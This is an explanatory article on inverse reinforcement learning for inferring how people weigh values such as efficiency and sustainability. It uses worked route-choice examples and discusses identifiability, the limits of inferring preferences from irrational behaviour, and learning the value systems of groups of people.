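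*Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning* searches for the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable under this formula. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes margin methods like Abbeel and Ng's as highly effective when one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives, and introduces maximum entropy for cases where none is.

### The weight update

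Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt a version of the method that Wulfmeier and colleagues published in 2015, in which a neural network computes the reward. At this stage their network has a single layer with one weight per value, so it is just the weighted sum. The procedure is as follows:

1. Count how often, on average, the observed agent takes each action in each state during a trajectory. Call this μ(s, a).
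2. Guess a set of weights between 0 and 1.
3. Combine the value rewards into one reward function with these weights.
4. Compute the near-optimal policy for that reward function, which favours better actions but gives every action some probability.
5. Work out how often an agent with this policy would take each action in each state. Call this μ̂(s, a).
6. Adjust the weights according to the difference between the counts, and go back to step 3.

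For value number i, with a small step size λ, the adjustment is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + λ Σ (μ(s, a) − μ̂(s, a)) Rᵢ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Multiplying visits by rewards and adding up gives the average total an agent collects, so the rule amounts to

wᵢ ← wᵢ + λ × (observed total on value i − predicted total on value i)

The weight on safety rises if the real driver's journeys are safer than the simulated driver's, and the weight on comfort falls if they are less comfortable. The weights stop changing when the two drivers achieve the same average amount of every value. This is the condition Abbeel and Ng aimed for, so their performance guarantee carries over. Ziebart and colleagues add that when each action has only one possible outcome, the search is a convex problem, so small steps cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

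### One step with three routes

In an example with invented numbers, a driver makes many trips, taking a city route 50 per cent of the time, a ring road 40 per cent and a back road 10 per cent. The learner starts with weights of (0.5, 0.5) for efficiency and sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Observed share | Predicted with (0.5, 0.5) | Predicted after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
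| City | −1 | −3 | 50% | 27% | 38% |
| Ring road | −2 | −1 | 40% | 45% | 43% |
| Back road | −4 | 0 | 10% | 27% | 19% |

With the starting weights, the totals for the three routes are −2, −1.5 and −2. The formula turns these into the predicted shares in the fifth column.

The driver's average efficiency is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−4) = −1.7, and the same sum for sustainability gives −1.9. The predicted shares give −2.27 and −1.27. So the real driver is 0.57 better on efficiency than the model expects and 0.63 worse on sustainability. With a step size of 0.2, the weights become

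- efficiency: 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.57 ≈ 0.61
- sustainability: 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.63 ≈ 0.37

and all three predictions move towards the observed shares. Further steps take the weights to about (0.85, 0.31), where predictions and observations agree. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are (0.73, 0.27). The rescaling has to wait until the end. If the learner had to keep the sum at 1 throughout, it could not adjust for how consistent this driver is, and its best fit would be about (0.76, 0.24).

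### Predicting visits without listing routes

A road network has far too many routes to list, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the journey. Ziebart and colleagues get the visit counts from two passes over the network instead. The backward pass starts at the end of the journey and gives each state s a value V(s) that summarises everything reachable from it. If action a leads from s to s′,

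Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

and the probability of taking action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). An ordinary planner would set V(s) to the largest Q and always take that action. The forward pass places the agent at its starting point, spreads its probability over the next states according to these action probabilities, and repeats this step by step. Adding up the probabilities over all steps gives the expected visits.

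The logarithm of a sum makes a difference wherever routes branch. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths between two points, two of which share their first stretch. A model that compares only the best continuation of each action splits traffic equally at the first junction, so the separate path gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. Under the maximum entropy model, each path gets a third. The first model can mislead someone who wants to learn values. If a driver really did split trips equally among the three paths, the separate path would get less traffic than the model predicts, and fitting the model would lower the weight of whatever that path is good for. An oddity of the maximum entropy model is that it counts two nearly identical routes as two options, and so predicts more traffic for the pair than it would for a single route.

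Both passes visit every state. When there are too many states for that, a learner can estimate the totals from simulated trajectories. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach, alternating between reward updates and policy updates.

### Road features and values

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers, whom they recorded around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance on average, compared with 77.3 per cent for the model that compares actions one junction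 at a time and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The improvements were statistically significant, but travel time alone already accounted for most of what the drivers did.

The researchers assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, but the 22 features they used were road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and kinds of turn. We cannot tell from a large weight on miles of interstate whether drivers use interstates because they are fast or because they are less stressful.

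When each feature is itself a learned value, each weight applies to a possible reason for the choice. There are also fewer weights to estimate, and a match between the learned policy and the person is easier to interpret, because it means the policy is as safe and as comfortable, on average, as the person. These benefits depend on the learned scores being accurate. If the efficiency function overrates highways, a driver who likes them for some other reason will appear to care a lot about efficiency. Leaving a value off the list can also distort the weights, because the learner can explain the behaviour only by adjusting the weights on the values it has. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features capture the true reward only approximately, the learned policy's performance suffers in proportion to the largest error, but they give no such assurance about the weights.

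### Six simulated firefighters

In the Firefighters environment, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated six agents whose weights on professionalism and proximity ran from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2. They estimated each agent's weights first with the true value rewards and then with the learned ones, and ran every experiment ten times.

The weights inferred with the true rewards matched the agents' actual weights to three decimal places. The table gives the results with the learned rewards. For each agent, it compares the average scores, on the true rewards, of 1,000 trajectories from the agent's policy with those of 1,000 from the learned policy. The last column is the share of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories that the learned model and the agent ranked the same way.

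| True weights | Learned weights | Professionalism (agent / learned) | Proximity (agent / learned) | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.001, 1.000) | 4.25 / 4.24 | 3.50 / 3.48 | 99.2% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.201, 0.800) | 4.38 / 4.39 | 3.40 / 3.38 | 99.5% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.401, 0.601) | 4.53 / 4.52 | 3.28 / 3.26 | 99.3% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.601, 0.401) | 4.64 / 4.66 | 3.15 / 3.16 | 99.6% |
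| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.800, 0.201) | 4.79 / 4.81 | 3.06 / 3.06 | 99.4% |
| (1, 0) | (1.000, 0.002) | 4.91 / 4.91 | 2.92 / 2.92 | 99.4% |

The small errors in the learned grounding had little effect on the inferred weights, none of which was off by more than 0.002. Preference predictions were almost perfect when the true rewards were used, so nearly all the remaining mistakes come from the grounding. According to the paper, the model also judges poor trajectories correctly, although it learned the weights only from an agent's own policy. This is because each total is a weighted sum of scores, so correct scores and weights give the correct total for any trajectory, including those the agent would never choose.

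The paper also reports that the error in visit counts ended below 0.005, but it averages this error over every combination of state and action, which makes the figure look more impressive than it is. The environment has 1,200 states, counting the building's floors, and seven actions, counting the two for moving between floors. That gives 8,400 combinations, and an agent can visit at most 50 of them in a 50-step trajectory. Two policies with nothing in common would differ by only about 0.012 on this measure, so the weights and the scores in the table are better evidence.

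The results show that the algorithm can recover weights from agents that fit its assumptions perfectly. The researchers built the agents with a weighted sum of the same two values and with the same kind of randomness that the algorithm assumes, computed with the same backward pass. The outcome of each action was certain, so the test did not cover cases where rule-breaking may go undetected, which the group proposes to use to model norms.

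The algorithm also received visit counts calculated from each agent's true policy, which is like watching the agent forever, rather than a limited record of its behaviour. The spread of the scores gives a rough idea of how much error a limited record would introduce. An agent's average professionalism over 1,000 trajectories varied by about 0.04 between repetitions, while agents whose weights differ by 0.2 were about 0.13 apart. This noise could move an estimated weight by several hundredths. With ten trajectories, the noise would be ten times as large, about 0.4, and the two most extreme agents were only 0.66 apart. Ten trajectories could therefore hardly separate an agent that cares only about professionalism from one that weighs the two values equally.

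In Roadworld, the learned policies reproduced the agents' routes, but some learned weights differed noticeably from the true ones because different weights can lead to the same routes.

### Short and unreliable records

Abbeel and Ng prove a bound on how many trajectories are enough to imitate an expert. With k features scored between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ, a tolerated loss of ε in total reward and a permitted failure probability of δ, it suffices to observe

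m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories. For three values, a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 out of a possible 10 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, this comes to about 2,900. The bound is cautious. In their grid-world tests a few trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's performance.

In a driving simulator, they used one two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles, and the learned policies imitated all five. The weights also looked sensible. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for a driver who avoided other cars and +0.23 for one who tried to hit them. But the demonstrator had no true weights to compare these with.

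A short record of behaviour can make the observed feature totals uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result that deals with this by adding a penalty on large weights. The penalty is stronger for features whose totals are less certain, and it can push weights to zero. This is reasonable for predicting routes, but it makes low weights ambiguous if they are supposed to describe a person's values. A low weight on comfort, for example, may mean that the person does not care about comfort or that comfort was rarely at stake.

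*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) estimates weights from human demonstrations using one policy that takes the weights as an input. It searches for the weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable, and doesn't need to plan again for each guess. The search starts from several points, including equal weights, and the final estimate is the average of the results. Averaging makes the estimate steadier, but it can hide disagreement between the results. If the results differ a lot but explain the actions equally well, their average may explain the actions worse than any single result does.

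*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard maximum entropy approach for several demonstrators who share one reward function but differ in skill. Each has an *inverse temperature* β that multiplies the Q values, so a demonstrator with a high β nearly always takes the best action and one with a β near zero acts almost at random. The researcher sets each β in advance, based on how far the demonstrator is said to fall short of the optimum. For a single agent with a weighted-sum reward, multiplying β by a constant has the same effect as multiplying all the weights by that constant. Weights of (2, 1) with β = 1 therefore predict the same behaviour as weights of (4, 2) with β = 0.5, and a wrong β doesn't change the inferred ratio of the weights as long as their overall size can adjust.

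### Unknown rewards and unknown weights

All of this takes the value rewards as given. Learning them together with the weights, from behaviour alone, is much harder, even with many agents to observe. Suppose that every driver cares about safety (S) and comfort (C), and that each gives safety at least as much weight as comfort. Let B be an equal blend of the two, ½S + ½C. Then

w₁S + w₂C = (w₁ − w₂)S + 2w₂B

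A driver with weights of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on comfort can also be described as having weights of 0.4 on safety and 0.6 on an equal blend of the two. Every driver in the group can be redescribed this way, with weights that are never negative and still sum to 1, so the drivers' behaviour cannot show that comfort, rather than the blend, is a separate value.

Methods for several objectives therefore need more information. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the experts share features of states and actions and differ only in their private weights, much as agents in the Madrid group's model share a grounding. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) proposes a framework for multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning that uses preference comparisons containing errors.

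*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reverses the Madrid group's second task. Its method learns from many comparisons, each recording which of two pieces of behaviour is better under a given list of weights. It first learns a separate reward for each objective, and then a policy that can follow any weights it receives. This suits users who can say how much each objective matters to them, whereas the Madrid group's method is meant for people whose weights have to be inferred from their behaviour.

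## When does the evidence settle the weights?

Suppose we know the scores of the two routes in the driver's example and see the driver take the highway. The highway is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability. Write w for the driver's weight on efficiency and 1 − w for the weight on sustainability, so that the two sum to 1. A driver who follows the weighted sum takes the highway only if

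−0.3w + 0.8(1 − w) ≥ 0, which means w ≤ 8/11 ≈ 0.73

The driver in the example has a w of 2/3, but somebody who cares equally about both values, or only about fuel, would make the same choice. Watching more choices between the same two routes doesn't help determine w, because the driver takes the highway every time.

A different choice would narrow the range. Suppose the driver later accepts a loss of 0.6 on sustainability for a gain of 0.5 on efficiency. Then 0.5w − 0.6(1 − w) ≥ 0, so w is at least 6/11, or about 0.55. Together, the two choices place w between 0.55 and 0.73. This range excludes equal weights, but 2/3 is only one of many values it allows.

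A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data could in principle determine its value. The driver's weight is not identifiable from these two choices, however often the driver repeats them.

### Cutting down the set of weights

Every choice of an option e over an option e′ gives an inequality of the same form:

**w** · (G(e) − G(e′)) ≥ 0

The weights that explain a choice form a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary. With two values, the possible weights lie on a line from 0 to 1, and each choice cuts the line at one point. With three values, they fill a triangle whose corners stand for people who care about only one value, and each choice cuts the triangle along a straight line. The weights that explain all of a person's choices are those on the correct side of every cut. They always form a region without dents or holes, because if two sets of weights explain the choices,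 so does any average of the two.

If one route is better on every value, all non-negative weights predict that the driver will take it, so the choice rules out none of them. A choice is useful when the driver gives up some of one value for some of another, and which weights it rules out depends on the rate of exchange. Accepting a loss of 6 for a gain of 5 rules out the same weights as accepting a loss of 0.6 for a gain of 0.5.

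A road network with a finite number of routes gives only a finite number of constraints on the weights. The choices of a driver who never makes a mistake are therefore consistent with a range of weights, except in special cases such as exact ties.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

Random errors help to settle the weights for the same reason that they help to settle the scores: they show how large a lead is. Suppose the driver has weights of (2, 1) and chooses with the randomness that maximum entropy methods assume. The highway's total is 0.2 higher than the city route's, so the driver takes it on 55 per cent of trips. In the other choice, the more efficient option leads by 0.4, so the driver takes it on 60 per cent of trips. Each percentage now gives an equation instead of an inequality:

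−0.3w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0.2

0.5w₁ − 0.6w₂ = 0.4

The only solution is (2, 1). One equation would not have been enough, because a driver with weights of (0.4, 0.4) also takes the highway on 55 per cent of trips. In the other case, though, that driver would choose the more efficient option only 49 per cent of the time.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses the same kind of counting for games in which a leader moves and a follower responds. If the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d features and the follower has at most d actions, one fixed pair of policies cannot determine the weights. For example, a follower choosing between two routes gives only one equation, which is not enough to determine two weights.

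### Which ambiguities survive when the values are fixed

When the whole reward function is unknown, inverse reinforcement learning faces further ambiguities. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward for every step also changes nothing if all trajectories have the same length. (If they differ in length, a positive constant makes long journeys more attractive.)

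The remaining ambiguity is *potential-based shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward changes only by the potential of the last state minus that of the first. In a road network, for example, a reward could add 5 points for entering the old town and deduct 5 for leaving it. A driver who passes through gains nothing, so the extra points do not affect the choice of route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that an expert's behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to such a potential.

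Fixing the value rewards removes most of this freedom. The learner can no longer add points for the old town, because it can only reweight safety, comfort and the other values on its list. The overall scale of the weights may remain undetermined, but it does not affect the priorities. Constants and shaping terms make the weights ambiguous only if some combination of the value rewards produces them.

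In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) consider agents whose degree of randomness is known. They prove that two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour exactly when their reward functions differ by a shaping term, ignoring states and actions that the agent can never reach. When every action has a single possible outcome, the weights are identifiable unless some combination of the values, with coefficients that are not all zero, has the same total along every route from a given start.

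The city route and the highway alone fail this test. The combination 0.8 × efficiency + 0.3 × sustainability equals −2.04 on both, so adding any multiple of (0.8, 0.3) to a driver's weights doesn't change how often the driver takes each route. The weights (2, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) differ by twice (0.8, 0.3), so they predict the same choices. Adding a third route with a different value for this combination would distinguish the two sets of weights.

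The test depends on the roads and the value rewards, not on the driver's weights. So if we can recover one driver's weights on a road network, we can recover every driver's, provided that they all choose with the assumed randomness.

Even when the weights pass the test, estimating them accurately can take many journeys. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories, so halving the error takes four times as many. They also prove that no method can do substantially better when each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct. Their measure of error counts mistakes more heavily when they change behaviour. If two values nearly always rise and fall together, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes what the agent does, so the estimate can divide the weight between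 them badly even when the measured error is small. If two values vary equally across a driver's journeys and have a correlation of 0.95, estimating the trade-off between them takes about 20 times as many journeys as it would if they were uncorrelated.

The guarantee also covers agents that do not fit the model. For these agents, the estimate converges to the weights that best fit their behaviour. More data will make the estimate more precise, but not necessarily closer to the agent's priorities.

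### The wrong weights in Roadworld

The route-choice experiment by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows how large the ambiguity can be. They simulated ten drivers with different weights, and the table includes six of them. The last column gives the results of the test used for the firefighters, which compares random pairs of trajectories.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted |
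|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row gives no weight to sustainability and twice as much weight to efficiency as to comfort. The learned weights are small but nonzero for sustainability and only slightly lower for comfort than for efficiency. Yet the learned policy reproduced this driver's routes exactly, as it did for all ten drivers in every repetition.

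Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the mismatch to correlation. In their network, roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so the algorithm can move weight from efficiency to sustainability and still predict the same routes. Because it stops at the first weights it finds that reproduce every route, the weights it returns depend partly on where the search began.

The drivers' consistency matters too, because they always took the best route and so their behaviour supplied only inequalities that the weights had to satisfy. The simulated firefighters acted with some randomness, and the same algorithm recovered their weights to within 0.002. The two environments differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness, but the theorem by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives a reason to expect that randomness helps. Correlated values do not make the weights unidentifiable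 unless some combination of the values is exactly constant, so drivers who sometimes took second-best routes, with a known degree of randomness, should eventually have revealed their weights.

### Predicting choices and knowing priorities

Whether the wrong weights matter depends on how they are used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* compares data sources and later uses by identifying which changes to the reward function leave each unaffected. An ambiguity in the data is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result. The ambiguity is harmless for planning this driver's routes on this network, but harmful if a program tells the driver "you care about sustainability" or negotiates on that basis.

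The second driver's model is right about every route the driver takes, but it ranks one pair of options in twenty incorrectly. These errors count even by the Madrid group's standard, which considers only whether the model ranks options correctly.

The errors could become much more common in a place where saving time no longer saves fuel. If the same driver moved to a mountain region, they might have to choose between a valley road and a steep pass. Suppose the pass scores 1 point higher on efficiency, 4 points lower on sustainability and the same on comfort. With the true weights, the pass scores 0.67 higher overall. With the learned weights, it scores about 0.15 lower (0.447 − 4 × 0.148 ≈ −0.15), so a navigation system using them would choose the valley road. The Roadworld experiment used the same road network for learning and testing, so its accuracy figures provide little evidence of how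 well the learned weights would work in a new region.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* looks for a reward under which the follower would respond approximately as it would under the exact reward, instead of trying to recover the exact reward itself. This is a sensible aim for a leader who only needs to predict the follower's response, but it would not be enough for somebody who wants to know why the follower responds that way.

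### When people make mistakes

So far the agents have either chosen perfectly or made random errors of a known kind. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers people whose mistakes are systematic. It describes a person using a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

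For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. So even if we knew what somebody would do in every situation, we couldn't rule out any reward function as a description of what they want unless we assumed something about how they plan. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever policy a machine then follows on the person's behalf, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

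One might hope to escape by preferring simple explanations, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then point to three explanations that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
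- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these three explanations from the policy. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter than these. A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule them out. It also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person has the opposite desires and always acts against them, because reversing both parts takes only a few extra lines of code.

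These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that gives any chosen explanation a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most of us would accept is more complex than the three absurd ones. An accurate account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and centuries of work have not produced a simple rule for deciding.

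The weighted-sum model excludes most of the absurd explanations. Its weights sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero, and they are never negative, so they cannot describe a driver who wants to waste time and fuel. The model can represent a reward for "whatever the driver does" only if some mixture of safety, comfort and the other values happens to reproduce it. These restrictions are examples of assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

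A less absurd version of the problem remains. Suppose a driver gives efficiency and sustainability equal weight but notices only half of the fuel that the car burns. This driver acts on

efficiency + 0.5 × sustainability

and so behaves exactly like a driver with weights of (2, 1) who judges fuel correctly. If the mistake is the same everywhere, they will behave alike on every road network in the world. But they would want different things from a navigation system that measures fuel accurately. Both accept a loss of 0.6 on sustainability for a gain of 0.5 on efficiency. For the driver with weights of (2, 1) this is a gain of 0.4, while for the other it is a loss of 0.1.

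### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann think a few modest assumptions and enough data might be sufficient for the task, and they review several attempts.

The most common assumption is that people are rational apart from random noise, as in maximum entropy methods. This goes wrong when a person repeats the same mistake, because the repetition counts as evidence of a preference. Evans and colleagues model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate them along with the preferences. This works only for biases that the researcher has thought of. A more flexible method starts with a planner that is close to rational and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this method promising, though it was still under review when they wrote. They are more sceptical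 of treating biases as the best use of limited brainpower, an approach that seems extremely difficult in practice and would assume that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

Other kinds of evidence can separate some mistakes from values. Someone could show the driver the true fuel consumption of both routes before each trip. If the driver then refuses the loss of 0.6 on sustainability, the earlier choices probably came from an error about fuel. Asking people directly also helps, but an answer is itself behaviour, and learning from it requires assuming that people understand the question and mostly mean what they say. That assumption is still normative, but it is easier to accept than the assumption that people always plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements about one another's preferences and irrationality often agree, which suggests that people already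 share such assumptions.

### More environments

If we know how an agent plans, observing it in a second environment can resolve much of the ambiguity about its reward function. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that act with the randomness assumed in maximum entropy models. They show that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors.

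Suppose, in the old town example, that the 5 points for entering and the deduction of 5 for leaving are attached to particular streets. They cancel as long as every way out carries the deduction. If the city opens a new exit without one, a driver who passes through can keep 5 points, so only a driver who has this reward will start making detours through the old town. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, in terms of potentials, that recovery fails if the same change to the reward function is a non-trivial shaping term in both environments.

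*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses several experts who share one reward function. When drivers instead have different value weights, one driver's choices provide no evidence about another's priorities, so learning an individual's weights would require observing that person in different settings.

A single trip in the mountains could expose the error in the Roadworld weights. If the driver takes the pass, the weight on sustainability can be at most a quarter of the weight on efficiency. The learned weights are 0.148 on sustainability and 0.447 on efficiency. A quarter of 0.447 is 0.112, so this choice would rule them out.

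### Asking about poor options

Comparisons of rejected options help settle the weights as well as the scores. In the earlier example, a city route, a ring road and a back road had scores of (−1, −3), (−2, −1) and (−4, 0). Suppose a driver always takes the ring road. Preferring it to the city route means w is at most 2/3, and preferring it to the back road means w is at least 1/3. If the driver also prefers the city route to the back road, neither of which they ever take, then w must be at least 1/2, which halves the remaining range.

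The Roadworld learner was trained only on the best routes. Its mistakes appeared when the researchers tested it on random pairs of trajectories, which included many poor ones. Asking the simulated drivers to compare such pairs would have constrained the weights in ways that their own journeys could not.

### Choosing the next question

A system that can ask questions can look for one that divides the remaining range of weights in half, instead of waiting for a useful choice to come up. After the two choices at the start, w lies between 6/11 and 8/11. A driver at the midpoint, 7/11, would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a trade that gains 0.4 on efficiency and loses 0.7 on sustainability, so the system can offer that trade. The example's driver, whose w is 2/3, would accept, which narrows the range to between 7/11 and 8/11 (about 0.64 to 0.73).

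If the answers are perfectly reliable, seven questions of this kind narrow the weight from anywhere between 0 and 1 to an interval less than 0.01 wide. If the questions cut the line at random points instead, it takes about 200 on average. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave such *active learning* to future work. They expect to need it because a fixed dataset may not cover a complex environment and cannot capture changes in values over time.

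The most informative questions are also the hardest to answer. For a driver with weights of (2, 1), the gain of 0.4 and the loss of 0.7 nearly balance, so under the Bradley-Terry model the driver accepts only 52 per cent of the time. The system could ask about larger amounts in the same ratio. With a gain of 4 and a loss of 7, the driver accepts 73 per cent of the time, so the system needs fewer repetitions to tell which side of the midpoint the weight is on. But there may be no real journey with such large differences, so the driver might have to answer a hypothetical question.

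## How are the value systems of different groups learned?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a society by one grounding that everybody shares, a few value systems built on it, and a rule that assigns each person to one of them. The people who share a value system form a *cluster*. The authors expect such clusters to exist because people who grow up in the same social surroundings absorb similar priorities. Clusters are useful for a route planner, for example, because most people leave too few recorded choices for it to estimate separate weights for each user, and one set of weights for everybody would suit only people whose priorities are close to the average.

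### Measuring a description of a society

Three measures say how good such a description is. To see how they work, take the earlier example in which a city route, a ring road and a back road score (−1, −3), (−2, −1) and (−4, 0) on efficiency and sustainability. Four drivers rank the routes:

| Driver | Overall ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ana | city, ring, back |
| Ben | ring, city, back |
| Cleo | back, ring, city |
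| Dan | ring, back, city |

Suppose the model has two value systems. One gives efficiency a weight of 0.8 and ranks the routes as Ana does, while the other gives it a weight of 0.2 and ranks them as Cleo does. Ben fits better with Ana, and Dan fits better with Cleo.

*Representativeness* is the share of each person's overall comparisons that the assigned value system reproduces, averaged over people. There are three pairs of routes. The assigned value systems reproduce all three comparisons for Ana and Cleo and two of the three each for Ben and Dan, so representativeness is 0.83.

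*Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar value systems disagree. Ana's and Cleo's value systems rank every pair of routes differently, so conciseness is 1. Adding a third value system, with a weight of 0.55 on efficiency, that ranks the routes exactly as Ben does raises representativeness to 0.92. But this value system differs from Ana's on only one pair in three, so conciseness falls to 0.33. The name is slightly misleading, because the measure depends on how similar the two closest clusters are, not on how many clusters there are.

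*Coherence* measures how well the grounding reproduces the drivers' comparisons. Suppose all four drivers agree with the efficiency scores, but Dan thinks the ring road is more sustainable than the back road because he counts noise in villages. The grounding reproduces every sustainability comparison for the other three drivers and two out of three for Dan, so its coherence is 0.92 for sustainability. It is 1 for efficiency, and the average is 0.96. No grounding could score 1 on average, because Dan and the other drivers disagree about sustainability.

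More clusters usually mean better representativeness and worse conciseness, so the learner needs a rule for balancing the two. The 2025 paper divides conciseness by the share of comparisons the model gets wrong, and a higher result is better. In the example, two clusters score 6 and three score 4, so two are better. The 2026 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divides the share of errors by 1 plus conciseness, and a lower result is better. With this formula, two clusters score 0.083 and three score 0.063, so three are better. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues changed the formula partly to give representativeness priority. The number of groups a society appears to contain therefore depends partly on which formula the researcher chooses, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that its choice needs more experimental support.

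### Assigning people and refitting the model

The 2025 algorithm needs two kinds of comparison from each person: which of two options better promotes each value, and which the person prefers overall. The researcher sets the largest number of clusters allowed. After starting with random networks and weights, the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Assign each person to the value system that best reproduces that person's overall comparisons.
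2. Adjust the weights of every cluster, and the shared grounding, to lower the loss.

This is a form of *expectation-maximisation*, a standard way of finding groups when neither the groups nor their members are known in advance. "Representing Human Values as Weighted Sums of Learned Reward Functions" adapts it from a method that Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024 for training language models on the preferences of different groups.

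The loss in step 2 has three parts:

loss = choice error − separation + Σᵢ λᵢ × grounding errorᵢ

The choice error is the cross-entropy between people's overall preferences and the predictions of their cluster's value system. Separation rewards clusters for predicting different preferences. It stands in for conciseness, which is a count of disagreements and so gives the learner no slope to follow. The grounding error is the cross-entropy on comparisons about value i alone. (Both papers print a minus sign before the last part in the main equation, but the 2026 pseudocode has the plus that the method needs.)

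The numbers λᵢ are *Lagrange multipliers*, adjustable penalties that give the grounding priority. Without them, the learner could improve its predictions by changing what "safety" means until the safety scores matched people's choices. The algorithm records the best coherence it has reached on each value. When coherence on safety drops below that record, the penalty for safety errors grows until correcting the safety scores outweighs any gain in predicting choices. While coherence stays at its best, the penalty slowly shrinks. In a test on Swiss train journeys with the penalties held at their low starting values, the model predicted choices better, but coherence on time fell from 1 to 0.642. A weight on "time" in that model would have applied to something that travellers often would not recognise as saving time.

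Learning the grounding first and freezing it before estimating the weights may leave no suitable weights, as in the earlier example with three options and two groundings. Learning both together reduces this risk. On the training data, a single set of weights reproduced 80.7 per cent of choices when learned together with the grounding, and 75.0 per cent when the grounding was fixed first.

### Escaping poor solutions

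The two steps can settle on a bad grouping. If Ben starts in Cleo's cluster and pulls its weights towards his own, he may fit well enough to stay there, even though another division of the four drivers would suit everybody better. The algorithm therefore keeps four to eight candidate solutions in memory and returns to them repeatedly, choosing better ones more often.

Sometimes the algorithm changes the chosen solution at random before improving it. It may delete a cluster and distribute its members among the others, or create a new one and move each person into it with 10 per cent probability. It also adds random noise to the weights and the grounding, with more noise when the solution fits badly. It then runs the two steps again and stores the result. When the memory is full, it discards the worst solution, but never the one with the best coherence or the best balance between representativeness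 and conciseness.

The search does not fully solve the problem of choosing how many clusters to use. Step 1 is based only on how well a value system fits each person, so it favours having many value systems to choose from. In the 2025 experiments, the algorithm always used as many clusters as the researchers allowed.

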